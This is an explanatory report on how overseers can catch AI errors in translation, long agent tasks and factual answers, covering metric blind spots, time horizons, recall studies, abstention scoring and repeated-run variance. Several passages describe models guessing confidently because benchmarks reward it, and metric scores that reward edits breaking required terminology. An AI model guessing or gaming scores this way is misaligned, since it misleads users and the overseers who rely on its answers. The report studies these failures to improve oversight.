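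Sometimes the glossary itself causes the error. The Polish glossary had the same translation for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" was translated as the equivalent of "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A version that replaced the second term with a synonym got a higher automatic quality score. It reads better but breaks the glossary. An overseer who relied on that score alone would reward the wrong edits wherever the exact term is required.

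### Using rarity to decide what to review

With text input, a program can look up each word's frequency before the model runs, calculate the share of rare words in each passage and send those with the highest shares to a specialist. This takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The threshold should come from a sample of local documents, since the 40% that marked Galen's worst passages has no special meaning for contracts or patient records.

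Word frequency doesn't identify technical terms made of common words, such as "pull request". "Prison" and "jail", which Xu and colleagues found hard to translate, are common words too. A program should therefore also search the input for glossary terms. It can then flag any passage where the required translation is missing from the output.

Speech is harder because a rare word in the audio may never reach the transcript. A program that checked the MIT transcript for rare words might flag the odd spelling "zeitz", but it would miss the errors that look most natural to a reader, such as "lawrence". It would also flag "Lorenz" in a transcript that had the name right.

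The warning then has to come from somewhere other than the transcript. An appointment system may show that a recording is a medication review, which is a reason to check it even if the transcript looks ordinary. Given a list of the patient's drugs or the people invited to a meeting, a program can search for words that sound like an expected name and mark the place in the recording. It can't find a name that isn't listed, but a second recognizer may expose the error by transcribing the name differently from the first. In either case the reviewer needs to hear the audio, because "lawrence" looks normal in the transcript.

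## Long-range structure in documents and long tasks

A long-range error is a conflict between distant parts of a text or task. For example, a contract may set a condition in its second clause and ignore it in its thirtieth, or a translation may call someone "he" for three paragraphs and then switch to "she". A reviewer who checks one sentence or step at a time can catch a garbled drug name but not a long-range error, because no single sentence or step reveals the conflict.

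A machine translation of a Chinese news article called the same new app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. An English reader who saw only one of these names would have little reason to doubt it. Software has similar errors. Suppose an AI agent is building a booking system and decides early to store appointment times in UTC, the international standard time. Sixty steps later, it writes the code for reminder emails and treats the stored times as local. Each piece of code looks reasonable and may pass its own tests, but customers in New York get reminders with the wrong hour.

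### From single sentences to whole documents

The app example comes from *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018). Other researchers had just reported that a system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on ratings of one sentence at a time. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to choose between the same human and machine translations, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles of about eight sentences.

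When the translators judged meaning, they preferred the machine's version for 50% of the single sentences but only 37% of the whole articles. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred it for 32% of the sentences and 22% of the articles. The translators often disagreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was between 0.13 and 0.32), and Läubli and colleagues didn't count the errors behind the change. One likely cause is that the system translated each sentence separately, without access to what it had called the app two sentences earlier.

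### Terms in financial reports

Current language models can read a whole document while they translate it, which should help with consistency. Semenov and colleagues tested this in part of the WMT25 terminology task, using passages of up to 2,000 words from the annual reports of Hong Kong's monetary authority, to be translated between English and Chinese. Each passage came with a dictionary of up to 1,000 entries. The four competing systems used between 73% and 84% of the required terms.

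Both tests included three of those systems and the organisers' baseline. Consistency here means how often a system used its most common translation of a term.

| System | Required terms used: sentences | Required terms used: documents | Consistency: sentences | Consistency: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlendur | 92.9% | 78.7% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MeGuMa | 97.4% | 79.5% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| CommandA-WMT | 79.9% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 91.5% |
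| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 90.7% | 54.7% | 87.5% | 81.9% |

Accuracy fell for three of the four, but consistency rose for three. Semenov and colleagues suggest that a system working on a document can copy its earlier choices, while a system working on separate sentences has to choose again each time. In the financial reports, the systems mostly stuck to one translation of a term, but it often wasn't the one in the dictionary. The main problem there was therefore probably different from the one that Läubli and colleagues found.

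Length can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. The subject, the languages, the size of the dictionary and the way of counting correct terms also changed, and Erlendur used a different underlying model. On documents of similar length, MeGuMa used 97% of the required terms when translating into Chinese and 62% when translating into English.

### Automatic metrics on long texts

An automatic quality metric can help an overseer find inconsistent documents only if it gives them worse scores than consistent ones. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) tested eight such metrics on machine translations, averaging 11 sentences each, from English into French, Spanish and German. They damaged each translation in one of several ways and checked whether the metric gave the original a better score; guessing would be right half the time.

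Some of the damage was easy to see, such as missing, repeated or shuffled sentences. Nearly all the metrics detected it in at least 90% of cases when they scored one sentence at a time. Other edits were meant to make the document worse while leaving every sentence acceptable. For example, one French article repeatedly used the word "crise" (crisis), and the edit changed one mention to "tourmente" (turmoil).

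COMETKiwi, a metric that needs only the source and the translation, rated the original translation above the altered one in 38% of these word swaps when scoring single sentences and in 58% when scoring nine sentences together. BERTScore did so in 79% with either amount of text, but it compares the translation with a human one. The human translation contained the original word in 56% of cases and the replacement in under 5%, so BERTScore could rate the original higher by matching words, without detecting any inconsistency.

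Longer passages also made obvious errors harder to detect. A metric based on the language model GPT-4o-mini detected missing sentences in 93% of cases when it scored three sentences at a time, but in only 75% when it scored nine. Dahan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring about three sentences together. This is a sensible compromise for a general score, but it can't detect a conflict between the first page and the tenth.

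These results may make the metrics look worse than they are. A good French editor might not object to "tourmente", so a metric that ignores the change isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model, and a current one might do better. Semenov and colleagues gave two stronger models the whole document and asked them to grade three sentences at a time. GPT-4o, one of the two, sometimes reported a terminology error where the translation matched the dictionary exactly. Nobody had yet compared either model's grades with human ones.

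### Do errors compound with length?

A well-known argument holds that language models must become unreliable over long outputs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a version of it in 2023. If a model has the same chance e of making an error at every token, and the errors are independent, the chance that a text of n tokens has no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being entirely correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%.

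But models do write long texts that hold together. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the mistake lies in treating all tokens alike. Most tokens follow from grammar and the words just before them. Only a few, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context or on general knowledge, such as a fact, a reference back to an earlier person or a "not". They give these k key tokens an error rate a, and the rest a much lower rate b:

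chance of a correct text ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 950 have an error rate of 0.001%. The chance that all the key tokens are correct is 0.605, and the chance that all the others are correct is 0.991, so the chance of a correct text is about 60%.

The contrast between 0.004% and 60% is a little misleading, because the second calculation assumes far fewer errors. It implies about half an error per text on average, compared with ten in the first. If those few errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the old formula would also give about 60%. What separates the two models is what happens as texts get longer, and that depends on how quickly the number of key tokens grows. With the same error rates, a text of 10,000 tokens could come out very differently:

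| Growth in key tokens | Key tokens | Chance of a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 55% |
| With the square root of length | 158 | 19% |
| In proportion to length | 500 | 0.6% |

Only part of this model rests on measurements. Arbuzov and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text become much easier to predict when a model has the distant context. Models' performance on long-text tasks was closely related to how well they predicted those tokens and almost unrelated to how well they predicted the other 91%. In the example, increasing the number of key tokens from 50 to 90 lowers the chance of a correct text from 60% to 40%.

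The error rates in the example are made up, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured both rates and the number of key tokens on the same benchmark. They also assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. As indirect support, they mainly cite methods that can compress the context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. The 9% figure doesn't support this assumption, because if it holds at every length, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text, and the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

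Their follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, concedes that reliability is still hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. It also re-examines several results in which accuracy falls steeply, and concludes that the fall tracks factors such as the number of facts a model has to combine, rather than the number of tokens itself. This helps explain why a long, repetitive report may be safer than a short contract full of cross-references. But longer documents often contain more facts to combine, so length will remain a useful warning sign for many overseers.

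Neither formula accounts for a model correcting its own mistakes, which would make long outputs safer. But Arbuzov and colleagues also say that after an error on a key token, the model may write a fluent continuation that agrees with the error. A reviewer who starts reading halfway through would then see no inconsistency.

### Success on long agent tasks

The best-known evidence on how task length affects agents comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took.

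In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Long tasks are becoming much more feasible, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length.

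The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. An overseer would probably care more about the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, than about the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fitting other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon for recent models or cut their 50% horizon by about a third. The blogger ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that different ways of treating the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in those completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

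METR's data also offer a rough test of the compounding argument. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, a model that completed 90% of three-minute tasks would complete only 35% of thirty-minute ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks got hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which doesn't fit a constant risk per minute. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. This evidence isn't decisive because, as METR points out, the results at any length depend heavily on which kinds of task are common at that length.

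Real work is usually messier than a test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day, since the employee knows the background and often has to deal with other people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

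The kind of task can matter as much as its length, so an overseer who knows only the length can miss large differences in success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents in October 2026 completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the figure for March. But their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

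### Where long runs go wrong

A time horizon records whether a model finished the task, but not where it went wrong. An agent may fail a long task because it forgot an early decision, which is a long-range error. It may also fail because the task contained one step it could never have done, and that step would be just as hard in a five-minute task.

The essay *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* suggests that models are weaker on long tasks partly because they get less practice at them. Developers can make short training tasks more easily and run more of them with the same amount of compute. This would help explain why added length seems to hurt models' performance more than people's, but it doesn't identify the step at which a run fails.

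Wang, Wen and colleagues sorted failed agent runs and found that the fault in most of them lay in a plan or policy. A sample of failed runs can't show how often plans are faulty in general, but this one suggests that many failures begin with a decision that governs later steps. If so, a reviewer who inspects only the last few actions could easily miss the cause.

### What reviewers need to see

The simplest remedy is to give the reviewer the whole document or run, including when measuring error rates. An operator who estimates quality from randomly chosen paragraphs will miss most long-range errors and may conclude that the model no longer makes them. A sample of complete documents takes longer to read, but it can reveal conflicts between their parts.

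But nobody can read every long run in full, and a 27-hour task may leave a very long record. Reviewers can instead check the decisions that later steps depend on. In the 1,000-token example, the 50 key tokens account for 98% of the expected errors. If a checker found and fixed 80% of the errors at those tokens, the chance of a correct text would rise from 60% to 90%. Checking 50 random tokens equally well would raise it only to about 61%. This calculation assumes someone knows which tokens are key and ignores the time needed to look up the distant context for each.

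Some of these decisions are easy to identify. A reviewer of the booking system could approve the rule about UTC when the agent makes it, then have a program flag all later code that handles times. The reviewer would check that code against the rule instead of reading all sixty steps.

For translation, a program can list every version of each term side by side. Semenov and colleagues already measure consistency in a similar way. They use a language model to find how each term was translated in each paragraph, then a program to compare the results. Such a list would have put the three names for the Chinese app in one row, making the inconsistency easy to see. It wouldn't reveal a term that is wrong in the same way throughout, so the translation still needs a glossary check.

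Forgotten conditions are harder to detect, because a condition can take many forms and the passage that breaks one may not mention it. A reviewer can list the main conditions at the start and check the finished work against each one. To catch violations of conditions not on the list, someone still has to read all of the work.

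## Factual recall and abstention

A wrong fact usually fits in one sentence, so a reviewer can find it without comparing distant parts of a document, but that sentence rarely looks wrong. Suppose someone asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it names a band other than Oasis, the correct answer. The model may never have stored the fact in training, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it for this question. Either way, it also guessed when it should have said that it didn't know.

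These causes need different remedies. A fact the model never stored has to come from more training or a document. The model may recall a stored fact if it works on the question longer. Guessing will stop only if the model gets better at deciding when to abstain. Accuracy alone can't show which remedy a wrong answer needs.

### Testing storage and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers nearly always include in their training text. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers recreated the context in which the fact had probably appeared in its training text. They gave the model the original passage, typically about 100 words long and cut off just before the answer, and the model continued it. In a second version, a question replaced the last sentence of the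 passage. The model answered each version eight times without reasoning first. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the answers to either version were right.

To test recall, Calderon and colleagues asked the model four questions about a fact without showing it the passage. Two were direct questions that followed the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two reversed that order ("Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). They counted the model as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each question were correct. They ran the test with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

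The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Models built for thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. They accept that working out answers from other facts could explain part of the difference, but each question needed only one fact, so there was little to work out.

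Increasing model size mainly improved the storage of facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Some of that growth was inevitable, because an error counts as a recall failure only if the model has stored the fact.

The definitions also widen the measured gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two questions, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each recall question would pass all four only 75% of the time. The passage also narrows down the possible answers, so a model may sometimes complete it by guessing, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The estimate that a quarter to a third of facts are stored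 but not directly recallable is therefore probably somewhat high.

### Obscure facts and reversed questions

Comparisons between kinds of fact are safer because every fact is tested the same way. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, a gap of five points. The gap in recall was much larger. The table counts only facts the model had stored.

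| Stored facts recalled | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular pages | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, obscure pages | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | about 93% |

Unlike many rare words in speech, obscure Wikipedia facts seem to appear often enough in training for models to store them, but not often enough for models to recall them reliably. Thinking before answering helped most where direct recall was weakest, and it nearly closed the gap between direct and reversed questions.

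Earlier researchers called models' trouble with reversed questions the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that a model learns a fact in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues doubt this, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four answers. That evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a model can sometimes answer by elimination. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model that can recall where the other three bands played theirs can pick Oasis without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

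Obscurity is a more useful warning sign for an overseer than whether a question is reversed, because a program can look up how many people view a page before the model answers. Whether a question is reversed depends on the order in which the training text mentioned things, which a reviewer can seldom know.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues tested facts from Wikipedia, which are relatively prominent, and warn that their results may not hold elsewhere. A model may have stored 95% of the facts they tested but almost nothing about a small supplier's delivery terms. They also tested only facts with a single accepted answer.

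In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives the 27th. The 32 models had to answer from memory, in most cases with thinking switched on. The three strongest gave a wrong answer or none of the documented answers on fewer than 3% of the questions, but the best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on only 52.4% of them.

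The low failure rate suggests that strong models can recall many facts from obscure pages. However, Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, also supported each answer, so the test doesn't cover facts found only on one obscure page. Most users wouldn't object to a model that gives only the usual date for Mother Teresa's birth. Leaving out the other answers matters more when the dispute itself is important, as with the number of casualties in a battle. A reviewer who checks the model's figure against one source may confirm it without learning that other sources disagree.

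### Training a model to recall what it has stored

If strong models fail mainly at recall, training might improve their recall without teaching them new facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned a reward, and anything else earned nothing. The models had to answer without reasoning, and the researchers removed every test question about a fact in the training set.

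Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On the Natural Questions dataset, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. A 72-billion-parameter model improved from 35% to 50%, so the gain isn't confined to small models.

The models seem to have stored most of these answers already. With one or two attempts, a trained model often did as well as the original did with 16 or 32, and with 256 attempts the original could usually find the same answers. Training made these answers, which had been unlikely, the model's most likely ones. It worked best on questions the original model sometimes got right. It fixed about half of the errors on questions the original answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts, but only 6% to 13% on questions it didn't answer correctly in any of the 128. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, accuracy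 stayed at around 4% to 5%.

This kind of training can reduce recall errors, but not on the hardest facts. It may also encourage guessing, since a model gets no more reward for declining to answer than for making something up.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards of this kind are a main reason models keep guessing. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

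The first half of their argument concerns the base model, which learns to imitate a large body of text before any further training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because many pages mention it, but if it has never seen a person's birthday, it can't do better than one chance in 365. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how often a further birthday statement will be new to the model. The estimate is the share of birthday statements in the training text that appear exactly once. This works because a statement left out of the training text would be new to the model only if it appeared nowhere else in it. If 20% of the statements appear once, then about 20% of further ones will be new.

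Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a base model will be wrong about at least 20% or so of birthdays. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would be a poor imitation of its training text, which mostly just states the date. They derive this from a more general result:

rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid

The second rate comes from an imagined test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model that writes only valid statements can in effect tell valid statements from errors. When facts follow no pattern and the model has never seen them, it misjudges up to half of the statements, and nearly everything it writes about those facts is false.

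This is consistent with the 95% to 98% storage that Calderon and colleagues found. The argument about birthdays applies to facts that hardly appear in the training text, such as one found in a single obituary, whereas most facts in Wikipedia are probably repeated elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues also stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

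Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training hasn't stopped the guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to these benchmarks will tend to get models that guess. In their view, a few special tests for hallucination won't change this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

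### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

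With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. At 75%, it can expect zero. At 60%, it can expect to lose 0.6 points and should decline, although ordinary grading would give it an average of 0.6 points for answering.

The rule gives a model a reason to decline but no way to estimate how likely it is to be right. It also penalizes all wrong answers equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a birthday that is one day off counts as much as a wrong drug dose. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, accepts, however, that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in some tasks, such as programming. A developer can run the code to see whether it works, but a reader can't tell whether a date is right by looking at it.

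*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on how the reward used in training affects guessing. The researchers trained three small models in two ways, once with points only for right answers and once with a version of Kalai's rule, which also penalises mistakes. They then scored every model with penalties for mistakes on two sets of questions. The models trained without penalties did worse in all six comparisons, often by a wide margin. This supports the claim that reward can produce guessing, although a model should do better under the rule it trained on. But training with penalties didn't produce good judgement. In five of the six cases, the models trained that way scored slightly less than the zero they would have got by declining every question.

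### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures how often models guess on hard factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and business, and a language model wrote them from authoritative sources. In October 2026, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy. It measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

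The published rates for leading models vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model. These companies face much the same benchmarks, so grading can't be the only influence on how much a model guesses.

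A low guessing rate means little on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the very small MiniCPM5-1B. The rate can also rise while the number of errors stays the same. A model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a guessing rate of 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its guessing rate rises to 67%.

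Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In the firm's results from around the start of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. That 22% is roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a higher guessing rate than Astra's. Carbon's net score of 54 and its guessing rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

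The net score is the same as Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5, where a wrong answer costs one point. Other penalties give very different comparisons:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if wrong answers are harmless, for instance because someone checks every answer. Carbon is better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. The table reuses one set of answers, though, and Fable 5.1 might have declined more often if the instructions had announced a three-point penalty. A reviewer would also want to know the share of answers that are wrong, which, excluding partial answers, is at most about 7% for Carbon and at least 24% for Fable 5.1. Both figures would probably be lower for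 everyday questions, because the test includes only hard ones.

AA-Omniscience is also one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' main ranking (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain in the index to fewer hallucinations. A developer can now move up a widely read ranking by training a model to decline to answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended.

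### Teaching models to abstain

Models often carry some information about whether they can answer a question, but don't act on it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared how strongly each model favoured openings such as "The answer is" and "Don't know" before it wrote its first word. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUC 0.81), but the models still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

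The researchers traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Some, mostly in the earlier layers, push the model towards answering. Others act later and push it towards declining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later ones, even by a factor of 1,000, hardly helped. A small separate network that read the activity of all these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, and wrongly refused 2.5 times fewer answerable questions.

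That result is encouraging, because simply making a model more cautious would reduce guesses but increase refusals. But the unanswerable questions in this study either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. A model may detect that a passage lacks information more easily than it detects that it cannot recall a date.

Terven and colleagues tested abstention on ordinary factual questions that all had answers. They compared several methods on Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. One was reinforcement learning with Kalai's rule. Another was a filter that prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true, and showed the answer only if the adjusted confidence was above the threshold. A third was a selector, a copy of the model trained separately on 8,000 examples to choose which answers to show. The table gives the results for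 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

| Method | Questions answered | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 26.4 | 4.5 |

Telling the original model about the threshold was not enough. The selector did best. Compared with the original model, it gave about 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 19 fewer right ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, which is more likely for questions about drug doses than for trivia.

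Reinforcement learning gave results that varied between training runs, which may be partly due to how it compares answers. The program samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the average. In the version of the rule that Terven and colleagues used, a higher threshold lowers the score of every attempt by the same amount, right or wrong. If every sampled response attempts an answer, that amount cancels out, and the model learns nothing from it about when to abstain. They did not show that this caused the variation between runs.

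The true error rates are probably lower than those in the table. A program marked an answer wrong unless it matched an accepted wording. When a person reviewed 62 of the answers marked wrong, with help from ChatGPT, 40 turned out to be correct. The sample wasn't random, so that proportion may not hold for the rest. The selector still did better than the filter after the corrections.

The more serious problem appeared when the researchers applied the selector to another question set, NQ-Open, without adjusting it. It answered only 9.5% of the questions, and the program marked 43% of those answers wrong. It would have scored higher by declining every question. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but the confidence levels it had learned on trivia no longer matched how often it was right. An operator who wants a model to abstain below 75% confidence therefore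 has to check, on a sample of its own users' questions, that answers above that level are right at least 75% of the time.

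## What repeated runs and second models reveal

An operator can look for errors without a reference answer by asking a model the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so separate runs can give different answers. Suppose an operator asks a model two questions ten times each. When asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model names the same wrong band every time. It gets the other question, an arithmetic problem, right six times and wrong four times.

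Disagreement between runs shows that the answer to the arithmetic problem is uncertain. All ten runs give the same wrong band, so comparing them doesn't reveal that error. A majority vote corrects the arithmetic but leaves the band wrong, and the matching answers seem to confirm it.

Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote over many runs will almost always pick the wrong answer. Disagreement between the runs would still show that the answer is unreliable, so it makes sense to send close votes to a person. Voting over only a few runs also helps little. If each run has a 60% chance of being right and there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote of three runs is right 65% of the time, a vote of 11 runs 75% and a vote of 101 runs 98%.

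### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians describe the difference between the two questions by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much single runs differ from that average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the error is the average squared distance from 1:

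| Question | Runs right | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0 of 10 | 1² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 6 of 10 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.40 |

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = sum of variances over all questions ÷ sum of errors over all questions

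Error-incoherence is 0.24 ÷ 1.40, or 17%, for the two questions together. For the arithmetic problem alone it is 60%, the same as the share of runs that were right. The two are always equal for a single question with right-or-wrong scoring. If the chance of a right answer is p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so their ratio is p. High error-incoherence therefore means that the errors are mostly on questions the model usually gets right, where another attempt is likely to help.

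Right-or-wrong scoring gives every wrong answer the same score, so ten different wrong bands would also count as pure bias. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the probability the model assigns to each option. The error is the negative logarithm of the right option's probability. They average the log probabilities over all runs and rescale the result into a single forecast. The error of that forecast replaces bias², and the variance measures how far the individual runs are from it. If there are two options and the model gives the right one 80% in one run and 20% in another, the combined forecast is 50%, with an error of 0.693. The average error of the two runs is 0.916, so the variance is the difference, 0.223, and the error-incoherence is 0.223/0.916, or 24%.

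### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs for agents to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 samples per question.

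Error-incoherence rose with the average length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the average number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

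Long reasoning may be a sign of inconsistency rather than its cause. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a good reason to run the question again, but only weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for all questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step: as the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

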